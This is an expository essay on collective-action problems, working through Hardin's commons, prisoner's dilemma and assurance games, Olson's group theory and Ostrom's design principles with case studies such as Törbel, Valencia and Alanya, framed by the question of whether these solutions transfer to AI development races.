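# Historical solutions to collective-action problems, and whether they transfer to AI

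## Collective-action problems and what it takes for a solution to transfer

In a collective-action problem, each party acts in its own interest, and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Fishing fleets that empty a sea face this problem, as do states that arm against each other and end up poorer and no safer. Some groups have solved such problems. Villages have shared pasture for centuries without ruining it, and governments have phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These cases are relevant to artificial intelligence because frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) and the states behind them may each want everyone to take more care, yet have reason not to go first. Whether an earlier solution would work for them depends on what made it work before.

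### Hardin's pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture "open to all". A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1. All the herders share the harm from overgrazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1.

Suppose ten herders share the pasture. An extra cow is worth 100 to its owner, but its grazing does 150 of damage, which the ten share equally. The owner bears 15 of that damage, so he gains 85 overall. If all ten herders add a cow, each gains 100 from his own cow but bears 15 in damage from each of the ten cows, so each loses 50. Yet no herder can do better by holding back alone. If the other nine each add a cow and he does not, he loses 135 instead of 50.

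Read literally, Hardin's symbols imply that the group roughly breaks even on the extra cow. Ruin requires the damage to exceed the gain, which is why the example sets the damage at 150. In general, if the gain is *b*, the damage is *c* and there are *n* herders, the trap exists whenever *c* is larger than *b* but *c*/*n* is smaller than *b*. With ten herders and a gain of 100, it exists for any damage between 100 and 1,000. It can exist with as few as two herders. In the example, a herder's net gain from adding a cow is 25 with two herders, 85 with ten and 98.5 with a hundred, but if everyone adds one, each herder loses 50 whatever the size of the group.

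Hardin took the scenario from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd, and he was not the first to revive it. Scientific American's *Climate Change Is a Fourfold Tragedy* recounts that the economist H. Scott Gordon had made much the same argument about fisheries in 1954. Hardin added a blunt view of the remedies. He thought appeals to conscience were worse than useless, because people who heed them leave the commons to those who don't, and because anyone asked to hold back also hears that he is a simpleton if he does so while others carry on. He wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and his examples included taxes and parking meters.

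However, his pasture is open to anyone and has no rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) follows the political scientist Elinor Ostrom in distinguishing such open access from a commons that a community with defined membership runs by its own rules.

### Kinds of goods

Much of what follows depends on whether one person's use of a good leaves less for others and whether anyone can stop people from using it.

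| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves others' share intact |
|---|---|---|
| **Users easy to exclude** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a subscription broadcast |
| **Users hard to exclude** | Common-pool resource: a fish stock, an open pasture | Public good: the beam of a lighthouse |

Collective-action problems are concentrated in the bottom row, where a free rider can benefit from others' restraint or effort without contributing. But the two cells differ in whether participants welcome newcomers. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) observed that firms splitting a fixed market want rivals to leave it, whereas a lobbying association wants as many members as it can get, because members don't use up the benefit and each pays less when more people share the cost. Herders sharing a pasture have much the same reason as the firms to want fewer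 newcomers.

A single problem can involve both kinds of good. Grass is a common-pool resource, while a working limit on the number of cattle is a public good for the herders, since it protects grazing even for those who did not campaign for it. To save the grass, the herders must first establish the limit, and each would rather leave that to the others.

### Two games that look alike

If only two herders share the pasture and split the damage equally, each bears 75 for every extra cow, whoever owns it. Each cell lists the first herder's payoff first.

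| | Second herder holds back | Second herder adds a cow |
|---|---|---|
| **First herder holds back** | 0, 0 | −75, 25 |
| **First herder adds a cow** | 25, −75 | −50, −50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In either column, the first herder is 25 better off with the extra cow.

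Olson quotes an example from the philosopher David Hume in which two neighbours could drain a meadow they own in common. Each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Suppose the drained meadow is worth 100 to each man, digging costs each of them 40, and one man digging alone achieves nothing.

| | Second neighbour digs | Second neighbour stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **First neighbour digs** | 60, 60 | −40, 0 |
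| **First neighbour stays home** | 0, −40 | 0, 0 |

Here each neighbour does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, so the obstacle is doubt about whether the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each neighbour should dig if he thinks the chance that the other will dig is better than 40 per cent, because at 40 per cent the expected gain (0.4 × 60) equals the expected loss (0.6 × 40). A promise from the other man, or seeing him carry a spade, might be enough to raise his estimate above that threshold.

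Confidence about what the other will do does not help the two herders, because each gains 25 by adding a cow whether his neighbour holds back or not. The payoffs have to change. With a fine of 30 on each extra cow, adding one alone would bring −5 instead of 25, and holding back would be the better choice whatever the neighbour did. On the pasture with ten herders, the fine would have to exceed 85.

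Repetition can deter cheating as a fine does. If each herder keeps to the limit only as long as the other does, a herder who cheats gains 25 this season and loses 50 in every later season. Cheating is then a loss overall for anyone who values each season's income at more than a third of the previous season's. As with the meadow, keeping to the limit becomes worthwhile for a herder who expects the other to keep to it. But this works only if each can count the other's cattle and both expect to graze there for years.

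The difference between the games matters even more among states, because no government above them can fine them. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) points out that the efficient outcome of a prisoner's dilemma may be impossible to sustain in an international system without a central authority, and that when the game is played only once, the lack of such an authority is fatal to the collective good. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum, summarizes Barrett's 2016 article on the same contrast: states struggle to enforce agreements to cooperate but find it relatively easy to coordinate. For example, a shared standard for measuring time is easy to sustain because a country that kept its own would mostly inconvenience itself.

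*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) makes a similar distinction for AI between developing common platforms, where interests mostly align, and competitive races, where they diverge.

### How contributions add up

Parties' efforts often don't count equally, though the discussion so far has assumed they do. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts global public goods by whose contributions they depend on. In a group of ten states, for example, nine might supply 10 units of effort each while the tenth supplies none.

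If the good depends on total effort, the group gets 90. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions works roughly this way, because every tonne counts the same, whoever emits it. Free riding is most tempting in this case, since a tenth state that cuts nothing still gets nearly the whole benefit. But the group can also do without a few members. A review that shares the title of Barrett's book, *Why Cooperate?*, notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for their cooperation to decide the matter. Scientific American reports three ways climate departs from the model, all studied by the political scientist Thomas Hale: some measures also bring private benefits to the country that takes them, some actors are much more willing than others to act, and action now makes later action easier. Each of these makes the dilemma somewhat less severe but doesn't remove it.

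With a weakest-link good, the group gets only as much as the smallest contribution. Eradicating polio is an example, because a single country where the virus still circulates can reinfect the others. A state gains nothing by free riding, since its own failure deprives it of the good too, so the incentives are close to those of the assurance game. The difficulty is that some countries lack the means to do their part or are at war. Other countries may have to pay for their vaccination campaigns, and may then disagree over who pays.

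A single-best-effort good depends only on the largest contribution. One example, from a talk by Barrett in Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), is deflecting an asteroid, which takes one successful mission; incomplete missions don't help. Any state that would gain more than the mission costs has reason to launch it alone. Such goods still tend to be undersupplied, according to the *Why Cooperate?* review, because leaders would rather have another capable country pay.

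Restraint can fall into more than one of these classes, depending on the harm. An extra cow eats a little more grass, so a pasture stays in decent shape if nine herders in ten keep to the limit. But a diseased cow can infect every herd on the hill. A rule that most people obey therefore works fairly well against overgrazing but may be almost worthless against disease, even though in both cases the village asks its members to keep an animal at home.

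### Group size, and the member who can act alone

Olson set out to refute the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it. Under his rule, a member will provide a collective good alone if his own gain exceeds the entire cost. In Olson's notation, this condition is *F* > *C*/*V*, where *F* is the member's fraction of the group's gain, *C* is the cost and *V* is the gain to the whole group.

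Suppose a watchman who keeps wolves off a shared pasture costs 150 a season and saves cattle worth 1,000. Anyone who owns more than 15 per cent of the cattle would gain by paying the whole wage. Six equal owners would each have nearly 17 per cent, so any of them could profitably pay. With ten equal owners, each would gain only 100, so none would pay alone. But if one of the ten owned 30 per cent of the cattle, he would gain 300, twice the wage. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". He called a group "intermediate" if nobody in it gains enough to act alone but members notice who is contributing, and he thought such a group might or might not act. In a "latent" group, which is so large that nobody notices one member's contribution, he expected no action without coercion or some "selective incentive", meaning a reward only for those who contribute or a penalty only for those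 who don't. His standard example is the closed shop, which makes union membership a condition of the job.

A group with a large member can still provide too little of a shared good. A second watchman might save another 400 worth of cattle for the same wage of 150. The group would gain 250, but the big owner will not pay 150 when his share of the savings is only 120. The small owners, already protected, pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it helps explain why large countries carry more than their share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. The same pattern applies to restraint. If one herder bore more than two thirds of the damage from overgrazing, he would stop adding cows while his neighbours went on adding theirs, because his share of the 150 in damage from each cow would exceed the 100 he earned from it.

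Olson's broader claim, that the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests, is less well supported than the rule behind it. The watchman example held the herd constant and divided it among more owners. Suppose instead that every newcomer brings his own cattle and that one watchman can guard them all. Each herder's gain then stays at 100 however many join, so the increase in numbers alone doesn't make anyone less willing to pay. A bigger group is also more likely to contain somebody rich or anxious enough to act. Any two herders could split the wage at 75 each and both be better off, though as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, such a subgroup then has its own collective-action problem, because each of the two would rather ride free.

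Two parts of the argument do hold up: organising takes more effort when more people have to agree, and each person's actions are harder to see in a large group. Olson also cited a study of committees at a large bank, in which subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. This is weak support, since a bank that wants a decision may well appoint a small committee on purpose.

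### When a solution transfers

A precedent transfers if and only if the new problem has the same structure, the conditions the old solution depended on still hold, and the solution can be in place in time.

Structure covers the game, the kind of good and how contributions add up. The two neighbours with the meadow need only a reliable promise. Promises would not save a village's pasture, because each herder there gains by breaking his word. Likewise, the success of a treaty that most states joined is little evidence that a treaty could prevent a danger that any one state can cause alone.

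Hardin described pollution as a problem with the same structure as the herders' but without the conditions that let their solution work. The polluter reasons as the herder does, except that he puts something into the commons instead of taking something out, and his share of the harm is smaller than the cost of cleaning up. Private property can avert the tragedy on land because land can be fenced, a condition farmers hardly notice they rely on. Air can't readily be fenced, so Hardin proposed taxes and coercive laws that make it cheaper to treat waste than to discharge it. A problem may therefore still be solvable when a condition is missing, but whoever recommends the precedent has to say what will replace that condition. A tax on smoke, for example, needs an authority that can collect it and a way to measure emissions.

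It is easy to overlook how long a past solution took, because we already know that it arrived. Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, says that groups that overcome their difficulties usually take quite some time and also need ingenious leadership. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the harm occurs and whether it can be undone. A village that is late to limit grazing may suffer only some bad years if the land can recover once the herd shrinks, but a whaling quota is useless if nations agree on it after the whales are extinct.

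## How communities have governed shared resources

Ostrom (1990) argued in *Governing the Commons* that people who share a resource can sometimes make their own rules for it and enforce them on one another, without relying on private ownership or state control. She disagreed with Hardin, who expected herders to ruin an open pasture unless someone with power over them stepped in, and who wrote in 1978 that the only alternatives were private enterprise and socialism. Her book also covers groups that tried this and failed.

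Ostrom argued, against Hardin, that herders can change the payoffs they face. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, a district attorney sets the payoffs, and the prisoners can't alter them. Herders who live in the same village can change theirs by meeting, agreeing on a limit and appointing someone to count the cows.

A single long-lasting commons would be enough to refute the claim that there are only two solutions, and there have been many. Villages, corporations and cooperatives hold four fifths of Switzerland's alpine territory as common property. Margaret McKean, who studied village commons in Japan, estimated that thousands of Japanese villages managed about 12 million hectares of forest and mountain meadow in common between 1600 and 1867. She had not found a commons that suffered ecological destruction while it was still held in common.

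### When the authority makes mistakes

In the book's opening chapter, *Reflections on the commons*, Ostrom tests the case for state control with a game between two herders. If both keep to their share of what the meadow can feed, each earns 10. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 11 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, each earns 0. A herder earns 1 more by cheating whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

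Suppose an outside authority fines every cheat 2 and never makes a mistake. Cheating on a partner who keeps to the limit then yields 9 instead of 11, and both herders keep to it. Ostrom then supposes that the authority judges each herder correctly only 70 per cent of the time, so it misses 30 per cent of cheats and fines 30 per cent of the herders who kept to the limit. The table gives the average payoffs. Where only one herder cheats, the cheat's payoff is listed first.

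| | No authority | Authority always right | Authority right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 9.4, 9.4 |
| **One cheats** | 11, −1 | 9, −1 | 9.6, −1.6 |
| **Both cheat** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 | −1.4, −1.4 |

In the last column, a herder again does better by cheating: he gets 9.6 rather than 9.4 if his partner holds back, and −1.4 rather than −1.6 if his partner cheats. Both herders therefore overgraze and end up with −1.4 each, which is worse than they would have done with no authority.

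To find how accurate the authority has to be, let *p* be the chance that it judges a herder correctly. A cheat then pays an average fine of 2*p*, and an honest herder pays 2(1 − *p*). If the partner holds back, restraint pays better when

10 − 2(1 − *p*) > 11 − 2*p*,

which simplifies to 4*p* > 3, or *p* > 0.75. If the partner cheats, the condition is −1 − 2(1 − *p*) > −2*p*, which gives the same answer. The authority has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

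That figure depends on the size of the fine and on the assumption that both kinds of mistake are equally likely. An authority that never fined an honest herder would need to catch only a little more than half of the cheats. Heavy fines can make up for poor information, but they can also take a lot from honest herders. Raising the fine to 10 would lower the threshold to 55 per cent, but an authority that was right 60 per cent of the time would then take an average of 4 from each honest herder, leaving him with 6.

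Private ownership has a different weakness. If the herders divide the meadow with a fence, and rain falls on one half this year and on the other half next year, one herder will have spare grass each year while the other has too little. They could trade grass or insure each other, but arranging that would take effort, and sharing the whole meadow already spreads the risk.

### A contract between the herders

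In Ostrom's alternative, the herders negotiate a contract before they put any animals on the meadow. They agree to divide the grazing equally and share the cost of an enforcer. If either refuses, they are back in the original game, where each can expect 0. An enforcer who charges 4 in total leaves each of them with 8, so both have reason to sign. They would sign as long as each one's share of the fee was less than 10.

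The enforcer can be a private party instead of a government. Businesses often use private arbitrators to settle contract disputes, and professional sports leagues employ their own officials. An arbitrator enforces only what the herders have agreed to, unlike the authority in the earlier game.

Ostrom assumes here that the contract's enforcer never fails, so the numbers alone do not show that the contract is better. If the herders' arbitrator imposed the same fine of 2 and was wrong 30 per cent of the time, the result would be the same as in the last column of the table. She favours the contract because herders are likely to be better informed than a distant agency. Herders who use a meadow every year have a fairly good idea of how many animals it can feed, and they see what their neighbours do, whereas the agency has to hire inspectors and make sure they do their job. She acknowledges that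 herders can also misjudge the meadow, and that their monitoring can break down.

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom reported that people in experiments with shared resources overharvest less and earn more as a group when they are allowed to talk, even though nothing binds them to what they say. Game theorists had predicted talking would make no difference.

### The alpine pastures of Törbel

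Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Its families own their fields and gardens privately but have shared the high summer meadows for centuries. On 1 February 1483 the residents signed articles founding an association to regulate the meadows, the forests and the waste land.

Only citizens of Törbel could use the village commons. An outsider who bought land there did not acquire grazing rights with it, and the existing members decided whether to admit him. A regulation of 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed during the winter, which stopped anyone from buying cattle in spring just to fatten them on the village's grass.

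A local official fined families that sent too many cows to the village's summer herd, and he kept half of each fine. He didn't have to search for the extra cows, because the animals were counted as they arrived. The count was needed to divide the cheese, since each family's share depended on how many cows it had sent. A family that hid a cow from the count would have lost that cow's share of the cheese.

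The villagers also had a simple way to divide timber. A forester marked the trees that were ready to fell, and teams from the eligible households cut them and piled the logs into roughly equal stacks. A lottery then decided who got which stack, so nobody gained by making one bigger than the rest.

Robert Netting, whose research in Törbel was Ostrom's source, found that the villagers had used both private and common ownership for at least five centuries and matched them to the land. Common ownership suited land that yielded little per hectare, could not be improved much and was useful only in large tracts. Netting therefore rejected the idea that the shared meadows were a relic from before private property. The grazing rule protected the meadows, and until the nineteenth century late marriage and emigration also did so by limiting the number of people who depended on them.

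### The irrigation courts of Valencia

Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, grow two or three crops a year in a climate too dry to support them on rain alone. Eight main canals carry water from the Turia River to about 16,000 hectares of farmland. Eighty-four irrigators from two of the canals met in a monastery in 1435 to approve formal regulations, but many of the rules for sharing water were already well established.

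The right to water belongs to the land. Plots that were irrigated before Christian forces recaptured Valencia from the Muslims in 1238 are entitled to it, and most other land in the area is not. When the river is low, as it usually is, the water passes from farm to farm along each channel in a fixed order. When his turn comes, a farmer opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he has to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, officials give priority to the crops in greatest need and decide how long each farmer may keep his gate open.

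The farmers on each of seven canals elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land that the canal serves. He employs ditch-riders to patrol the canal. The farmers watch the ditch-riders and each other while they wait their turn for water, and anyone with a complaint can take it to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The judges are the syndics, except for the one whose canal is involved. They question the parties with no lawyers present, decide at once and set any fine according to that canal's rules.

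The evidence on how much rule-breakers were fined comes from surviving books of fines in Castellón, which had a similar irrigation system. Cases brought by guards and farmers led to 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, the two years the books cover. The rules allowed heavy fines, but the actual ones were a few pennies at most and varied with the offence and probably with what the offender could afford.

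Ostrom used these books to estimate how often people cheated. About 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to take water illegally, a rough estimate based on a two-week rotation. The books record about 200 such offences a year, or 0.8 per cent of the 25,000 chances. The guards cannot have caught everyone, so the true rate must have been higher, but even if they missed three thefts out of four, it would have been only about 3 per cent.

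### The fishing sites of Alanya

Alanya, on the Turkish coast, had about 100 fishers, most of whom worked from small boats in crews of two or three. In the early 1970s they were competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative began experimenting with a way of taking turns, and after more than ten years of trial and error they arrived at the rules Ostrom describes.

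Every licensed fisher can take part, including those outside the cooperative. Each September the fishers list all the usable sites, which are far enough apart that a net at one does not block the fish from the next. They draw lots for their starting places. From September to January each boat moves one site east every day, and from January to May it moves one site west. The fish migrate along the coast and back over the same months, so every boat gets a fair chance at them.

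The fisher whose turn it is at a good site watches over it. He arrives early, so he will meet anyone who tries to take his place. He may defend his right by force, and the other fishers will support him because they want the same protection when their own turn comes. The fishers have settled the few breaches in the local coffeehouse.

This case is weaker evidence of durability than the other two, because the system was still young when Ostrom wrote. The system also solves a narrower problem, since the rotation decides where each boat fishes but does not limit the total catch. Turkish law did not limit the number of fishing licences either, so the rotation may stop fights over the best sites without preventing overfishing if many more boats arrive.

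### Too many nets at Mawelle

At Mawelle, a village in southern Sri Lanka, fishers caught anchovies from the beach with nets half a mile long. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, so the owners put all the nets in a fixed sequence and took turns at the two launching places. Three murders took place in the village during the two years Paul Alexander spent there, but he never saw a dispute about whose turn it was.

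But the rule did not limit the number of nets. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets a person who owned one share received 1/160 of the year's catch. If his two sons inherited that share jointly, each would receive only 1/320. If one of them instead took a share in a new net, there would be 168 shares and each son would receive 1/168. The brothers would nearly double their income, while everyone else would lose a little.

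In 1933 the government limited the nets to the number already in use (32 at Mawelle) but did not enforce the limit, and by 1945 the village had 71. A new limit in 1946 slowed the growth until 1964, when a local entrepreneur persuaded a member of parliament to help him register more nets. Another faction then used its own political connections to do the same, and together they added 24 nets to the existing 84.

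The other fishers tried to keep the newcomers out by starting the sequence again from net 1 before any new net could be launched. This worked twice. On the next attempt, in 1966, the two sides fought at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. By 1971 there were about 100 nets on a beach where 20 to 30 could be put to good use, and the average net was launched only seven times that year.

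Ostrom blames officials who neither enforced the limit nor let the fishers enforce one. That explains the events of the 1960s well. It explains less of the earlier growth, because many of the fishers were building nets and the three largest shareholders opposed a limit until 1946. Even if the government had left the fishers alone, they might not have agreed on a limit in time.

### The eight design principles

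The specific rules varied greatly, even between neighbouring irrigation systems in Spain, so Ostrom looked for general features that the long-lasting commons shared. She found seven in all of them and an eighth in the larger ones. She called this list of design principles speculative and was not yet willing to say that any of them was necessary. Other researchers have since tested them.

1. **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Otherwise outsiders can take whatever the members save. At Bodrum, west of Alanya, trawlers, part-time fishers and charter boats crowded into a fishery that had been doing well. The total catch stayed about the same, but the catch for a given amount of effort fell sharply.

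2. **Rules that suit local conditions.** This applies both to the limits on use and to what members contribute in return. A rule that works in one place may be useless in another. Farmers at Alicante could buy water by the hour at auction because a dam held a known supply. Valencia had no large reservoir until 1951, so a buyer there could not have known how much water an hour would bring.

3. **Users help to change the rules.** Rules made without them may overlook why they act as they do. The planners of a large irrigation scheme in Sri Lanka assumed in 1969 that farmers would apply about 8 feet of water a year to grow two rice crops. Farmers on the country's major projects used 12 to 15 feet, because extra water reduced the weeding and they paid little or nothing for it.

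4. **Monitors answer to the users.** A guard who answers to someone else may look after that person's interests. On the Kirindi Oya irrigation system in Sri Lanka, most farmers were tenants, but the officials who were supposed to punish them for wasting water owed their positions mainly to the larger landowners.

5. **Penalties start small and rise.** A heavy fine for a first offence can turn a usually honest person against the rules, while a penalty that never rises won't stop someone who cheats repeatedly. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a patrolman once found thirty people cutting poles for their vegetables before the official date. They included the heads of leading households and thought the date was too late to save their crops. Their penalty was a donation to the village school.

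6. **Disputes are quick and cheap to settle.** Even a simple rule can be unclear. If each household has to send one person to clean the canals, may it send a child? If nobody settles the question, families that send a strong adult will feel cheated and start sending children too, until the canals no longer get cleaned.

7. **Governments let users organise.** If officials recognise only their own rules, anyone who dislikes a local rule can appeal over the heads of the people who made it, as happened at Mawelle. Several governments nationalised village forests but could not hire enough foresters to protect them, and some of those they did hire took bribes. Forests that had been closed to outsiders became open to anyone.

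8. **Larger systems have several levels.** Rules for one canal do not settle how much water each canal may take from the river. In Valencia, each canal has its own officers, and the syndics meet to decide what to do when the whole river is low. In the Swiss Alps, some pastures suffered overuse because several villages shared them without any joint rules.

The principles depend on each other. A boundary keeps outsiders away but does not stop members from taking too much, and a limit on what members take is of little use if nobody checks that they keep to it.

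### Why monitoring was cheap

In all of Ostrom's long-lasting cases, the users did much of the monitoring themselves, even though monitoring looks like a collective-action problem of its own. A farmer who reports a thief protects everyone's water but makes an enemy, so he would do better to leave the reporting to someone else.

Rules for sharing a resource often placed a likely cheat next to the person he would harm. When irrigators take turns, the farmer finishing his turn might like to keep his gate open a little longer, and the next farmer might like to start early. Both are there at the changeover, so neither has to make a special trip to catch the other. In one Japanese village, the people cutting winter fodder lined up at one end of a field and advanced in step, mainly so that nobody would be hurt by a swinging sickle, but this also let them all see what the others were cutting.

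Communities could also pay monitors at little cost. Monitors in Törbel and Spain kept part of the fines, and Japanese patrolmen could demand money and saké from people they caught.

People who kept watch also learned whether their restraint was worthwhile. Ostrom thought that most users committed to following the rules as long as most others did, except in an emergency. A user who keeps watch and catches nobody learns that others are holding back too. Simpler models of repeated games leave this out because they assume that each player already knows what the others did in the last round.

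Ostrom found no case in which a single breach ended cooperation, though many of those models also assume it would. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one Japanese village broke the rules of the commons by sneaking in at night to cut trees larger than the rules allowed. Witnesses kept quiet because they sympathised and thought the trouble would pass. The villagers still took only what they desperately needed, and the commons survived. In another village, a drought made stealing water so tempting that even the guards could not be trusted. All the men patrolled the dikes together every night until the drought ended.

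### What the successful cases had in common

Ostrom chose her successful cases because they had lasted, so the features they share may not have caused their success. Comparing them with the failures helps, but there are only a few of each, and they differ in many ways. The conditions below are best read as reasons self-government was easier in these places.

The same families stayed for generations and expected their children to inherit the land, so they valued a pasture in good condition more than grazing a few extra cows for one summer. They also dealt with each other constantly, and someone who stole water might later need the victim's help. At Alanya the membership was less settled, but the fishers still met on the same coast day after day.

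None of the long-lasting groups of users was sharply divided by wealth, skill or ethnicity, which made it easier to find a rule that treated people alike, such as taking turns or drawing lots. At Bodrum, by contrast, six groups competed for the same fish with different equipment, and almost any limit would have favoured some of them over others.

People could easily see what others took. A cow on a mountain, an open water gate and a boat in the wrong place are hard to hide from someone who is already there. Groundwater use is harder to see, because a neighbour cannot tell by looking at a well how much its owner has pumped.

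People could usually recover from their mistakes. Ostrom thought it almost impossible to get the rules right at the first attempt in such complicated settings, and the fishers at Alanya had a decade to try out their rotation. If a village allowed a few too many cows one summer, it could allow fewer the next. But some of the groundwater basins under Los Angeles can be ruined for good if people pump so much that seawater gets in. The users of several basins negotiated limits in time, helped by the courts and by the gradual pace of the damage.

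## How well Ostrom's principles hold up, and whether they scale

Ostrom derived her principles from a small number of commons, and by 2010 other researchers had published enough studies to check them against many more. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás scored 91 studies from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. The 82 empirical studies were mostly favourable, but the nine theoretical ones averaged 2.33.

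The reviewers also examined 77 individual cases. They recorded whether the users of each resource had managed it well over the long term or had clearly failed, and whether there was evidence of each principle. They split three of the principles in two, which gave eleven features.

| Feature | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
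| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors at work | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors answer to the users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties start small and rise | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Disputes are cheap to settle | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
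| Governments let users organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Several levels of governance | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every feature was associated with success, and all the associations except the last were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The strongest association was for monitors who answer to the users. For example, households at Jylachitti, a forest in Nepal, paid and supervised two guards themselves. At Dhulikhel, another forest in Nepal, local authorities paid the guards, and by the end of the study people were taking too much timber.

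The table probably overstates the contrast. Cox and colleagues left the outcome blank when a report was ambiguous, so they compared only clear successes with clear failures. Many reports also lacked information on some of the features, so one row is based on only 22 cases.

Cox and colleagues kept five of Ostrom's principles unchanged and split each of the other three in two. The first split separates the boundaries of the group from the boundaries of the resource. The second separates how well the rules fit local conditions from the balance between what members contribute and what they receive. The third separates monitoring the users from monitoring the resource. A village that counts its cows but never checks the grass may be enforcing a limit that allows too many cows. Among four oyster fisheries in the United States, the two that assessed their stocks appeared to be more sustainable.

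Several critics thought the boundary principle was too rigid. Herding groups in the Sahel, for example, have overlapping zones and negotiate access as they need it. But these critics were not defending open access, and some said so.

### Which principles go together

In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) recoded 69 of the same cases, covering forests, irrigation systems and fisheries. They used a stricter test of success, which required that the resource had not deteriorated and that there was no sign of conflict or distrust among the users. The 39 cases that passed had 8.7 of the eleven features on average, compared with 4.3 for the other 30.

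| Features present | Irrigation systems that succeeded | Fisheries that succeeded | Forests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than six | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| More than nine | 86% | 100% | 83% |

Baggio and colleagues also write that every case with ten or eleven features succeeded, which their own figures for irrigation and forests contradict.

Because the features tend to occur together, the associations that Cox and colleagues found are hard to interpret individually. A village whose guards answer to the users probably also has clear boundaries and a way to settle disputes, so an association between accountable guards and success may reflect those other features too.

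Baggio and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis to find out which combinations mattered. This method treats each case as a list of features that are present or absent and looks for the combinations that lead to success. It needs complete information, which only 27 cases had. Most of the successful combinations included clear resource boundaries, benefits in proportion to contributions, accountable monitors and cheap dispute settlement, but always with five or six other features. Eleven features can combine in 2,048 ways, so 27 cases cover very few of the possibilities. When the researchers filled the gaps in the other 42 cases, assuming first that every unrecorded feature was absent and then that it was present, they became less confident in the exact combinations.

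In all three sectors, rules that suited local conditions and benefits that matched contributions were common among the successes and rare among the failures. Limits on who could take part seemed to matter more for fish, which move around, while monitoring seemed to matter more for forests and canals. The evidence on fisheries is thin, though, with 13 of the 20 cases lacking information on whether monitors answered to the users.

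### Talk and fines in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can change one rule and leave everything else alone. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, did this with talk and fines. In each round, eight people divided their tokens between a private market, which paid 5 for each token, and a shared one. If the group put *X* tokens into the shared market, it received

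23*X* − 0.25*X*²,

which the players split in proportion to what each had put in. Compared with leaving those tokens in the private market, the group gained 18*X* − 0.25*X*². This gain is largest at 36 tokens, where it is 324. But each player does better by adding tokens until his own gain stops growing, and if all eight do this, they put in 8 each. The total is then 64 tokens and the gain only 128, about 40 per cent of the maximum.

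Players who received 25 tokens a round did even worse than that when they could neither talk nor fine each other. The table shows how much of the maximum gain they captured under different rules. A player had to pay a fee to fine someone, so the last column subtracts both fees and fines.

| Rules | Share of the maximum gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
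| Repeated discussions | 73% | 73% |
| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with fines provided | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, and the group chose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Players who could fine each other but not talk ended up worse off than players without fines, because punishing each other cost more than they gained from the extra restraint. Groups that agreed on a plan and chose to have fines rarely had to use them. Groups that decided against fines captured only 56 per cent, but because the groups made this choice themselves, some of the difference may come from the kind of group that wanted fines rather than from the fines.

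Later experiments support the finding on talk more clearly than the one on fines. In a 2010 experiment by researchers at Arizona State University and Indiana University, players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens that grew back only if some were left. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talk improved the results and costly fines did not. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes another experiment in which fines did not raise the yield, whether or not the players could talk.

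### Objections to the principles

Ostrom started from commons that had lasted, and a commons that collapsed centuries ago may have left no regulations or books of fines to study. The later reviews include many failures, which partly corrects for this. But even a commons that failed had to last long enough for a researcher to find it, so if groups that followed the principles often broke up within a year or two, neither review would be likely to show it.

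The principles could also be associated with success because a healthy resource makes good rules easier to keep. Studies of forest guards show how hard it is to tell cause from effect. One study in the Kumaon Himalaya found that forests were in better condition where villagers had hired guards for more months of the year. Another, of 95 community-managed forests in India, found that forests with guards were in worse condition, and explained that villagers had hired guards because the forest was already in trouble. Experiments avoid this problem, but they have tested only a few of the principles, and only for short periods.

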